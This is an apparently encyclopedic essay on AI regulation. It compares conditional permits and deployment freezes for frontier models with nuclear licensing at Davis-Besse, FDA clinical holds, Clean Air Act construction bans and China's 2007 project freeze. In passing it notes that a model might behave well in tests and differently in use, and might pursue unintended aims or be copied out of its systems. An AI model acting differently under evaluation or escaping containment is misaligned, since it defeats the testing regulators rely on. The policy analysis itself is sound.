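# Conditional permits and deployment freezes tied to safety compliance for AI systems

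## What a conditional permit and a freeze are

Conditional permits and freezes would let a government stop a company from training or releasing an AI system because the company has failed a published safety threshold, and let it continue once it has corrected the failure. Some governments can already block a model's release or use, but hardly any law lets a regulator halt a training run because the developer missed a threshold written in advance.

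A published safety threshold is a limit, set in advance, on a system's risk, capabilities or safeguards, with stated consequences for a breach. Governments have two legal tools for acting on such a threshold. A conditional permit allows an activity to start or continue only while the holder meets stated conditions. A freeze is an order that stops new activity, such as a release, a training run or the building of a plant, until the party at fault corrects a stated failure. Environmental agencies, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have used such tools for decades. The debate about AI is largely over whether these tools would work for frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

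The European Union can restrict a model's access to its market, and the United States has already forced two models offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing regime because the department acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. The department used export-control law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. That month, Representative Lori Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something goes wrong with a powerful model (quoted in thezvi, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). In October the administration still had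 not published its framework for such decisions, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered, according to Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*.

### From training run to release

A model consists of weights, numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text covering nearly the whole public internet. In post-training, developers show the model worked examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When lawmakers first proposed thresholds based on computing power, the standard view was that pre-training used about 99 percent of the computation, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.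 By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow. A regulator who watches only for one very large pre-training run would miss more and more of the training.

An order could take effect before or during a training run. Runs fail often enough that developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which they can restart. A halt partway through therefore need not destroy the earlier work.

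Testing comes next and can take a long time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the company had spent over six months on evaluations and outside testing before it released GPT-4 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Before release, the developer's own staff may already be using the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by academics and staff of several AI companies, argues that this internal use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer prefers to sell what they produce.

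A developer can release a model either as an online service or by publishing its weights. With an online service, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and can switch the service off, as Anthropic did. Anyone can download published weights, and an order to the developer does not affect copies already downloaded.

So far American officials have mostly intervened when a model is released. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and began approving customers one by one. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, objected that this slowed only the release of models and that the gap between what the public can use and what the laboratories have internally would widen. He is right that such an order doesn't restrict training or internal use, though a company that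 cannot sell a model also has less money for the next one.

Stepping in earlier can prevent more harm, but there is less evidence to support an order. One good reason to act early is the risk of theft. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that there is little risk of anyone seizing and using a failed drug, whereas an outsider can steal the weights of a model that was never released. They raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, certain later modifications or even the operation of big data centres. But dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably do so during training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan note is when they are hardest to detect.

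### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends on who has to produce it. Under a permit, the developer may not go ahead until it has shown that the model is safe enough, whereas under a suspension power it may go ahead unless the regulator shows that the model is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues make much the same distinction between a licence, which is required beforehand, and a supervisory authority, which penalises failures afterwards with fines, public naming or, in the worst cases, exclusion from the market.

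A permit requirement changes what companies do long before a regulator rules on their applications. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take the next step. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would, so the firm tests more, and most of the expense comes from those tests rather than the agency's decision. A firm with other products on the way also wants the agency to think well of it. A suspension power instead gives developers a reason to test less, because fewer tests leave fewer bad results for the regulator to find. That is a reason to give a regulator with this power the others that Anderljung and colleagues list: to demand information, inspect sites and require audits.

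The choice of default matters most when nobody can quantify the risk. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Drug regulators mostly avoid this problem because they know, for example, that medicines can damage the liver, and they have decades of statistics on how often. Carpenter and Ezell argue that regulators of frontier models may face Knightian uncertainty and, worse, harms that no one has yet imagined. While such questions remain open, a model that needs a permit stays off the market, whereas a model subject only to a suspension power stays on it. More testing would not always settle these questions, because training may teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use.

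The burden of proof determines who bears the harm of delay. In a hypothetical case, one of fifty new models is dangerous, and finding out which takes sixty days. Under a permit, all fifty wait, and developers and their customers lose 49 × 60 = 2,940 model-days of harmless use. Under a suspension power, all fifty go on sale immediately, and the public is exposed to the dangerous one for sixty days. Which is better depends on how much damage that model can do in sixty days. If it was released as open weights, the exposure continues after that, because copies already downloaded can't be recalled.

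Most working regimes combine the two designs. A regulator that grants permits can normally withdraw them too. A regulator with a suspension power may also have the right to issue a provisional order, a short-lived emergency order that comes before the full finding and hearing. Such an order shortens the public's exposure if the model is harmful, but it sometimes stops a harmless one. The regulator carries the burden of proof when it imposes a freeze. Once any freeze is in force, the burden shifts to the developer, which must satisfy a release condition, meaning whatever it has to show before the regulator lifts the freeze.

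*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that procedural due process under the US Constitution requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Presumably a company whose model is already on sale could demand a fuller hearing than one still waiting for its first permit.

### Five questions for any regime

Five questions are enough to set one regime beside another, whatever the industry:

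1. What triggers the order?
2. Who decides?
3. What does the order stop?
4. How long does it last?
5. What ends it?

Suppose a health inspector finds mouse droppings in a restaurant's flour store and no hot water at the sinks. A written hygiene code lists both as triggers for closure. The inspector orders the closure on the spot, and the owner can appeal to a more senior official. The order stops the serving of food at that address, but the owner may still pay her cooks, scrub the shelves and run her other restaurant across town. The order has no fixed end date and lasts until the sinks have hot water, the mice are gone and an inspector has come back to check.

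Hardly anyone objects to this, because the code was written before the mice appeared, the hot water can be checked with a thermometer in a minute, and the inspector is plainly the right person to decide. For AI, no comparable instrument exists to test whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, and even who should decide is in dispute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would bring in licensed outside assessors.

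A freeze's duration is easy to confuse with its release condition. The best-known call for an AI freeze, an open letter of 2023, had only a duration. In the passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the signatories asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The passage sets no condition that a laboratory would have to meet before resuming. A later statement, backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had a release condition but no date. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, a condition that no single company could meet alone.

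### How licensing entered the debate

A little after the letter asked for a stop, licensing reached Congress at the hearing of May 2023, where Altman, the head of a leading developer, was among those who proposed it. He told the senators that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and give it the power to revoke licences. He would also set specific tests for a model to pass before deployment and require independent audits against stated thresholds. He did not think the models of the day needed this, and he wanted smaller companies and open-source work left out. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the idea to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a plant. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, preferred an approach like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A developer would have to make a case that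 the benefits outweigh the harms, and the agency could recall a product after launch. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the only witness who disagreed. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though Hendrix recorded that, when Graham pressed her, she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed Altman, according to Brookings, the Washington research institute, which itself thought licensing insufficient on its own.

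In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described three fears: that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely available, and that copies spread quickly. Even so, they would have reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, and they thought requiring them for 2023's models might be excessive.

Opponents of licensing doubted that it could work and objected to the effects it would have if it did. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made both objections in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement and that falling costs would soon make other developers too numerous to police. Training an image classifier to a given standard had become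 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, had taken fewer than 400 specialised chips and two months, at a cost they put below $1 million. In their view, a licence tied to computing power would be effective for a few years at most.

Those figures are for the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. By 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of reaching the frontier at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counted five to ten American firms that pay it. A regulator can find that few firms, but it is much harder to stop others from gaining a capability once those firms have reached it. On that point, the 2023 argument still looks largely sound.

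The other objection was about power. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that a few licensed companies would dominate the market and then the policy debate, and that thousands of applications built on one model would share its security flaws. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, published the argument that large firms can afford the paperwork and will help write requirements that keep newcomers out. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single AI "super-regulator" would conflict with the many agencies that already have authority over AI in their own fields. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can entrench incumbents and that an agency short of expertise is vulnerable to capture by the industry. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and cooling-off periods for officials who leave to work for the companies.

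Altman's enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate. Fortune (2025) found his testimony "worlds away" from his earlier appearance, as he now stressed innovation and continuing what had worked. The idea was then revived by politicians who want far more than he ever asked for. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to pause all advanced AI development immediately, until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.

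## Permission before each stage: nuclear plants and drug trials

In May 2023, senators heard AI compared to nuclear plants and new medicines. Companies in both industries need permission at more than one stage, and both regimes have run for decades. In one well-documented case, the nuclear regulator drafted a freeze but did not impose it.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. A company needs a construction permit to build one and an operating licence to run it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers this arrangement as one model for AI. The operating licence includes technical specifications, which set safety limits, the conditions under which the reactor may run and the checks the operator must carry out. An operator that no longer meets one of those conditions must take whatever remedy the specifications allow or shut the reactor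 down. It must do so without waiting for an NRC decision, but this only works if somebody notices the breach.

The NRC can also order a shutdown itself, by modifying, suspending or revoking the licence, but it rarely does. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists only one such order against an operating plant in the agency's first 28 years. The NRC issued it in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

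### The order that the NRC drafted and did not issue

The reactor core at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio sits in a steel vessel. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the vessel's head, a bolted lid six inches thick. The water inside contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes carbon steel. In early 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found nozzles that had cracked around their circumference. If such a crack goes all the way around, the pressure can force the nozzle out of the head, and coolant escapes through the hole.

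That August the NRC asked the operators of the twelve most suspect reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting the reactor down. The NRC's inspector general reported in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that by 1 November ten of the twelve had inspected their nozzles or agreed to shut down in time to do so. An eleventh got 19 extra days because it had already stood idle for part of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March.

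The NRC's staff had no direct evidence of a leak at Davis-Besse, but all six similar reactors built by the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. The staff drafted an order for a conditional freeze, which required FirstEnergy to shut the plant down by 31 December and keep it shut until an inspection gave reasonable assurance that the nozzles were free of defects. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the commissioners received the draft on 21 November.

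About six days later, a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue the order. FirstEnergy sent a list of commitments that afternoon. It would shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and provide extra training and dedicated staff. On 28 November, between twelve and sixteen NRC staff debated the offer for several hours and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three people wanted the order. The manager chairing the meeting then asked the narrower question of whether a nozzle would blow out, or anything else serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone thought it unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order. The agency later could not produce a record of the discussion or a list of who was there.

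The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so the staff had borrowed their criteria, five safety principles, from the procedure for amending licences. Two days after the vote, staff told the commissioners' assistants that Davis-Besse did not explicitly meet four of them. Staff expected the plant to meet the other principle, that the risk of damage to the reactor core should rise only minimally.

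GAO set out the calculation behind that judgement. NRC staff put the frequency of a nozzle failing and causing a loss of coolant at 2 × 10⁻² a year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 2.7 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 1 in 18,500, which would have roughly doubled the plant's baseline risk. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC estimated 5 × 10⁻⁶, though 7/52 of the annual figure is nearer 7 × 10⁻⁶. Under NRC guidance on relaxing technical specifications, any increase above 5 × 10⁻⁷ was unacceptable, so even the lower figure was ten times the limit. NRC officials answered that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted greater risks at other plants. GAO's consultants objected that the staff had calculated no margin of error and had left out corrosion.

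Davis-Besse ran without incident until 16 February. Inspectors then found cracks in five of its 69 nozzles, fewer and smaller than the NRC had allowed for. But in early March, workers discovered a cavity beside one nozzle, about five inches long and six inches deep, where boric acid had eaten through the carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held the coolant in, and it had not been designed to bear the pressure and had begun to bulge.

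FirstEnergy later estimated the leak that caused this at 0.025 gallons a minute. The technical specifications allowed one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, forty times as much. They also forbade any leak through the vessel and its fittings, but the operator's leakage measurements were far too coarse to reveal one so small. GAO described the NRC's position as a Catch-22, because the agency wanted proof of a leak before it would order a shutdown but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down.

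### Whether money decided it

The inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The commissioners unanimously rejected this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the agency considered costs only once it was satisfied about safety. He pointed to the unanimous second vote and to the August request, which had always allowed a later date if an operator could justify one. The cracks had also turned out much as the staff predicted, and he thought it unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they had not known about. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute either side.

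Cost was part of the discussions. FirstEnergy's president told the head of the NRC's reactor office that an earlier shutdown would hurt the company, and the office head told the inspector general that staff should consider such effects when they could do so and still maintain safety. Some of the practical worries were reasonable. One engineer believed that the country had only two sets of the inspection equipment, so a plant that closed in December might have sat idle for weeks waiting for one. Nobody has shown that the staff would have voted differently if the shutdown had cost nothing, and to that extent the inspector general's "in large part" goes beyond the evidence. But Meserve's reply relies on the second vote, in which the staff answered an easier question after splitting on the first.

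The NRC had chosen the 31 December deadline to give operators five months to make arrangements, without basing it on any technical analysis. When the commissioners' assistants asked why Davis-Besse would be safe on that day and unsafe the day after, the staff had no good answer. Anyone who publishes a safety threshold for AI should expect the same question from the first developer that narrowly misses it.

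The accounts conflict even on whether the NRC meant to use the order. The head of the reactor office told the inspector general that he never intended to issue it because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve wrote that no senior colleague remembered him raising such doubts, and that the agency would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not made its case. The inspector general also found that staff had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before they would close a plant. Meserve denied that too, and the draft order supports his denial, since it was based on a lack of reasonable assurance and did not allege a proven leak.

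### A restart that took two years

The shutdown that followed lasted far longer than planned and was based on FirstEnergy's commitment to keep the plant closed. On 13 March 2002 the NRC sent the company a letter confirming the steps it expected the company to take. One of them, as the NRC (2002) reminded FirstEnergy that May, was to get the agency's approval before restarting. A special panel, which the NRC describes in *0350 Oversight Panel for 2001*, monitored the repairs and judged whether the plant was ready. It worked from a checklist that included the sump of the emergency cooling system and the programme for managing boric acid, and the NRC closed each item as inspectors reported on it.

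The NRC had found that FirstEnergy put production ahead of safety. For over a decade, mainly because of the cost, the company had put off a modification that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect. The NRC therefore required more than a new vessel head. It also made restart depend on the plant's "safety culture", the priority that managers and staff give to safety, which no instrument can measure. According to GAO, doubts about the safety culture were still part of the reason for the delay in February 2004. The NRC approved the restart the following month, on condition that FirstEnergy commission an independent assessment of the safety culture every year for five years.

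The agency kept up extra inspections until 2009. It also fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, its largest fine ever, and the company paid another $28 million to settle with the Justice Department, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

### How the FDA holds a drug trial

A drug company, or sponsor, needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people. After animal tests, it files an application describing the drug and the proposed trial. The sponsor may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay a trial or suspend one already under way. Phase I trials look mainly for toxicity in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in patients. The sponsor then submits the whole record, and the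 FDA decides whether the drug may be sold.

Section 312.42 of the federal drug regulations gives the grounds for a hold. The FDA may stop a Phase I trial if:

- it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators lack the right training and experience;
- the brochure written for the investigators is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks;
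- the trial, for a life-threatening disease, shuts out eligible patients merely because they could have children.

In Phases II and III the agency may also act if the trial's design is clearly incapable of meeting its stated objectives.

Under these rules, regulators can stop a project because they lack information. The FDA can halt a drug trial if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge whether the drug is dangerous, without having to show that it is. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, however, the missing information helped the operator.

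A full hold stops all clinical work under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of it, such as doses above a certain level. When the FDA holds a trial that is already running, the sponsor may not put new subjects on the drug and should take existing ones off it, unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety.

The FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold, but it can skip that step if patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone but must give its reasons in writing within 30 days. To get the hold lifted, the sponsor must send a "complete response" that addresses every issue in the order. The FDA then has 30 days to reply in writing, saying whether it will lift the hold and why. A hold has no fixed end date, but if every study under an application stays on hold for a year, the agency may declare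 the application inactive.

The two 30-day deadlines have opposite defaults. A trial may start if the FDA does nothing for 30 days after the first application. If the agency doesn't answer a complete response within 30 days, it has missed its deadline, but the trial still may not resume until the agency allows it. A slow regulator therefore can't block a new trial by failing to answer, and a sponsor that has given cause for concern can't restart by waiting. A freeze on AI systems could use the same defaults unchanged.

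### What the gates depend on

Carpenter and Ezell ask what such a regime needs to work. In medicine, the FDA approves a molecule, which stays the same from one patient to the next, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. The sponsor is easy to identify, partly because it has to claim a patent. Trials are hard to run in secret because they involve hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians, and drugs are hard to sell in secret because insurers pay only for recognised products from recognised providers. Much the same is true of reactors, which nobody can build unnoticed.

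These regimes also need many staff. In 2004 the NRC had about 2,900 employees to oversee 104 reactors at 65 sites, with inspectors permanently stationed at every operating plant. Industry fees covered $546 million of the agency's $626 million budget. Bank oversight takes even more people. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of bank examiners in American government agencies at over 60,000.

The NRC missed a hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse, even though the plant had a fixed site, resident inspectors and a hazard that engineers had understood for decades. The NRC had warned operators about boric acid in 1988. French operators were already replacing vessel heads that showed signs of cracking. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen the deposits but did not know what they could mean. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Ohio broadcaster Ideastream (2002)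 that by 1998 the deposits on the vessel were so thick that staff could not see the metal. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. In 2000 it dropped its procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes, which it had rarely used.

The FDA has a different weakness, which is that it has less power over a sponsor after approval, once the sponsor has what it wanted. Carpenter and Ezell cite figures showing that companies whose new drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had committed to 85 further studies, and that five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. If an AI model's dangers emerge mostly after release, requiring approval before release will do little about them unless the regulator keeps some power over the developer afterwards.

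### The argument over an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell believe frontier AI meets few of these conditions so far. The first difficulty is defining what the regulator has approved, because a model, unlike a molecule, can change. Further training can alter what it does, and so can scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. A regulator that treats every change as a new product has to start again each time, while one that never does so will end up approving versions it hasn't tested. Evidence about one version may also be of little use in judging the next. The company that offers a model to the public may not be its developer, and may have its own safeguards but lack the developer's inside knowledge and capacity for testing.

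Another problem is that much of the safety testing of AI is limited to what the testers can imagine. It consists of red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which were limited in the same way and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The comparison is stronger in other respects. A regulator or a supplier of computing power could probably detect the training of a frontier model. Few firms can afford such training, and approval regimes seem to work best with few firms. Carpenter and Ezell worry that work will move to countries with looser rules, but drugs offer a hopeful precedent, because Europe long had the weaker regime and moved towards American standards. They see two main obstacles: enforcing the tests and restrictions, and the lack of established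 indicators of catastrophic risk. They say that neither makes an approval regime impossible.

Carpenter and Ezell would introduce approval requirements for AI gradually, as happened with drugs. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the federal government could inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but it could not block new ones beforehand. Premarket review began in the 1930s, after a series of crises and advances in pharmacology, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. For AI, the equivalent first steps would be registration, reporting and shared records of incidents. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms might leave no chance to learn from them.

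Mark and Scher, who call approval regulation a sound policy, start from that difficulty. They argue that governments usually act after a disaster, as when Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. But people might not recover from a disaster caused by an AI system that is more capable than they are and pursues aims nobody intended. Mark and Scher would therefore require developers to make the case for a model's safety before development starts. They would also require the AI counterpart of a reactor's accident-prevention features, such as cutting systems off from outside networks and preventing a model from being copied out of them. They expect most constitutional objections to fail and worry more that an agency's rule-making may be too slow for AI. That worry is hard to reconcile with their claim that an AI approval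 scheme would necessarily be more agile than its predecessors.

Their reply is a good argument for acting early, but the measurements are still missing, so an agency that received a safety case next month would have no agreed way to judge it. The clinical hold therefore looks easier to transfer to AI than the FDA's final approval. Approval would require a regulator to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, which nobody can yet do with much confidence. To hold a model for missing information, the regulator needs a published list of the tests and documents a developer must submit, and staff who can tell when something on it is absent or inadequate.

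## Freezes on new plants where the air misses a standard

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA rule on one reactor or one trial at a time. Air-pollution regulators in the United States and China consider air quality across a whole district, so a company that wants to build there can face a strict permit or a freeze because of pollution that others caused. In 2007 China went further and froze new projects across four companies until they fixed the problems at their existing plants.

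### The American permit

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on six pollutants in outdoor air: ozone, carbon monoxide, particulate matter, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and lead. The states measure all six and report to the EPA every year (McCarthy, *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations*, 1997). A place whose air exceeds a limit becomes a nonattainment area for that pollutant. Such an area may cover several counties or only a few city blocks. The states then write plans for cleaning the air and issue permits for factories (Congressional Research Service, *Cooperative Federalism and the Clean Air Act*, 2025).

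Anyone who wants to build a major source of pollution in a nonattainment area, or enlarge one, needs a conditional permit. "Major" usually means 100 tons or more of the pollutant a year, and less where the smog is worst. The statute, in the U.S. Code (2009), sets these main conditions:

- The plant must reach the lowest achievable emission rate. That is the strictest limit in any state's plan for that kind of plant, unless the company shows that nobody can meet it, or the strictest that any such plant has achieved in practice, if that is tighter.
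- The company must obtain offsets, which are cuts in the same pollutant from other sources.
- The company's other major plants in the state must comply with their own limits or be on a schedule for doing so.
- The company must show that the plant's benefits significantly outweigh its environmental and social costs.

The permit writer may consider cost when choosing pollution controls in areas that meet the standard, but cost carries much less weight in nonattainment areas.

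The offset ratio rises with the severity of the area's pollution. For ozone, it runs from 1.1 to 1 in the mildest areas to 1.5 to 1 in the worst. A source that will add 100 tons a year at a ratio of 1.2 to 1 must secure cuts of 1.2 × 100 = 120 tons a year. The company can close one of its own old boilers or pay another firm to cut its emissions. The area's emissions end up 20 tons a year lower than before the plant opened.

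The 1970 version of the Act required states to meet the standards by mid-1977 at the latest. Many were going to miss that deadline, and any new factory in a failing area would make the air worse. The EPA responded with the offset policy, which it set out in a ruling of 21 December 1976. Congress kept that ruling in force until July 1979, while the states prepared new plans, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

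Offsets would be hard to copy for AI. They work because a ton of sulphur dioxide from one chimney does roughly the same harm as a ton from one nearby. Nobody has a comparable unit for the risk from a model, and a developer whose new model helps people make weapons can't make up for it by withdrawing an old one. The condition about a company's other plants would be much easier to copy. A regulator could refuse a developer permission for a new model while its existing models were breaching their conditions.

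### The construction ban of 1979

In 1977 Congress added a harsher penalty, a ban on new major sources of pollution where a state missed a deadline. Each state had to submit a new plan for its nonattainment areas by 1 January 1979, get the EPA's approval by 30 June, and meet the standards by the end of 1982, or 1987 for areas with severe ozone or carbon monoxide problems. Very few states had approved plans in time, and on 1 July 1979 the EPA froze construction in more than 400 areas, according to GAO's *EPA's Sanctions Policy Is Not Consistent With The Clean Air Act* (1985).

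The freeze lifted only when the state got its plan approved, so a company could not end it by cleaning up its own plant. Most states got approval, and by April 1985 the freeze remained in about 75 areas. GAO credited the freeze with prompting most states to submit plans, though many officials doubted that it had much influence in the places where it had lasted six years.

The ban stopped very little construction. Officials told GAO that hardly anyone had wanted to build a large factory during the recession of the early 1980s. The EPA had also designed the ban to take effect gradually. A June 1979 memorandum exempted companies that had already applied for permits and limited the ban to the pollutant that exceeded the standard and the exact area where it did so. The memorandum also let the agency approve a state's incomplete plan if the state promised to finish it by a set date, and the agency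 did so for more than 30 states.

The 100-ton threshold left another gap, since a company could design its plant to emit slightly less. Illinois officials showed applicants how to stay below it, and the EPA thought this help should be encouraged as long as it did not defeat the purpose of the federal rules. AI developers would have the same incentive to stay just under the limit if a freeze applied only to training runs that used more than a certain amount of computation.

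In Washington, the EPA did not monitor the ban closely and had no complete national list of the areas under it until 1984. Its Chicago office, which was responsible for most of those areas, gave enforcement low priority and relied on an annual audit of two or three days in each state. Staff there could recall only one violation between mid-1982 and mid-1984, by a maker of drafting film. The company had received its permit in September 1980, and the EPA acted in January 1984. Some officials complained that the ban had kept companies from replacing old equipment with cleaner machines.

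The deadline for the air itself to meet the standards was the end of 1982. The EPA would not have the measurements it needed until mid-1983, so it predicted which areas would fail. Carbon monoxide had been falling by about 7 percent a year nationally. The agency multiplied this by three to get 21 percent, raised the limit of 9 parts per million by that percentage, and classed any area at 10.9 or above as likely to fail. This was wrong even on the EPA's own assumptions, because an area at 11.1 would fall to 8.9 after three years of 7 percent declines and so meet the limit. The EPA later admitted that it had left out the cumulative effect.

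In February 1983 the agency proposed to ban construction in 144 counties, 111 because it expected their air to miss the standard and 33 because their states had not met the planning requirements. States and members of Congress protested that the ban would punish places that had carried out every measure in an approved plan. In June a new EPA administrator dropped the proposal and asked for revised plans with later deadlines. Congress forbade the agency to spend money in fiscal year 1984 on imposing the ban in areas with approved plans. The EPA's lawyers had advised in December 1982 that the Act required the ban in areas that missed the standard, but in July 1983 they advised that it did not. GAO thought the earlier advice was right.

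The United States kept the freeze for states that had not done their paperwork but dropped it for states whose air was still dirty. The objection that prevailed in 1983 would apply to AI too. A developer whose model exceeded the limit after it had run every required test and installed every required safeguard would say that it had done everything asked of it. A regulator could enforce the freeze only if the law made exceeding the limit the trigger, in wording that the regulator's own lawyers could not later reinterpret.

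### The sanctions that largely replaced it

In 1990 Congress largely replaced the ban with sanctions that take effect later and block less construction. Once the EPA formally finds that a state has not submitted an acceptable plan or is not carrying one out, the state has 18 months to fix the problem. If it does not, the offset ratio normally rises to at least 2 to 1, so a source that adds 100 tons needs cuts of 200. After another six months the state also loses federal money for many highway projects in the area, though not for safety work or public transport. Dirty air alone does not trigger either penalty. This timetable was still in force in November 2025, when the EPA's *Status of Active Sanctions Clocks under the Clean Air Act* noted that the agency can pause the clock once measurements show that the air meets the standard.

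The EPA has rarely imposed the sanctions it has threatened. McCarthy counted 855 formal findings between 1990 and October 1997. The offset sanction took effect in 14 cases and the highway sanction in two, in small parts of Montana and Missouri. Six of the 14 offset sanctions began while the federal government was shut down and ended when it reopened. The other eight amount to fewer than one for every hundred findings.

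McCarthy's explanation is that the threat was usually enough, because states generally submitted acceptable plans within the 18 months. That is plausible, but a state can submit an acceptable plan and still have air that misses the standard. When the EPA threatened California's highway money in 2019, state and regional leaders worried more about the money than about the poor quality of their plans, which they thought would be too onerous to rewrite, according to Streetsblog California (2019). The money at stake is also less than it seems, since in the 1990s a state that corrected its plan within four years eventually received what the government had withheld. The Congressional Research Service (2020) attributes missed deadlines not only to slow state and local governments but also to lawsuits and late standards from the EPA.

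Much of this awkwardness comes from the American constitution. The federal government cannot order a state to enact a clean-air programme, so it puts pressure on the state by restricting new factories and withholding highway money. Its only other option is to impose a federal plan, which it has rarely done. A court forced the EPA to write one for six California counties, and Congress cancelled the plan in April 1995, less than two months after it took effect. An AI regulator could put pressure directly on the developer that fails a threshold, because that developer can also correct the failure.

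### China's freeze on four cities and four power groups

In China, a company may not start construction until the authorities approve an environmental impact assessment, as Dialogue Earth noted when the 2007 freeze began. An agency can therefore stop new building by withholding approval. The State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA), then the national regulator, first tried to use this power one project at a time. In January 2005 it halted 30 projects, most of them for generating electricity, because they lacked approved assessments, according to CECC's *Environmental Protection Agency Shuts Down Hydroelectric Power Projects* (2005). But The Economic Observer (2007) reported that companies told to stop found ways to delay the environmental procedures and sometimes refused to carry them out.

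On 10 January 2007 SEPA published a list of 82 offending projects, worth 112 billion yuan ($14 billion). This time it also suspended approvals for all new projects in the industrial cities of Tangshan, Lüliang, Liupanshui and Laiwu. The suspension also covered all new projects of Huaneng, Datang, Huadian and Guodian, four of the country's five largest power companies. Pan Yue, SEPA's deputy head, told China Daily (2007) that the agency had never before used such a strict measure against whole industries and local administrations.

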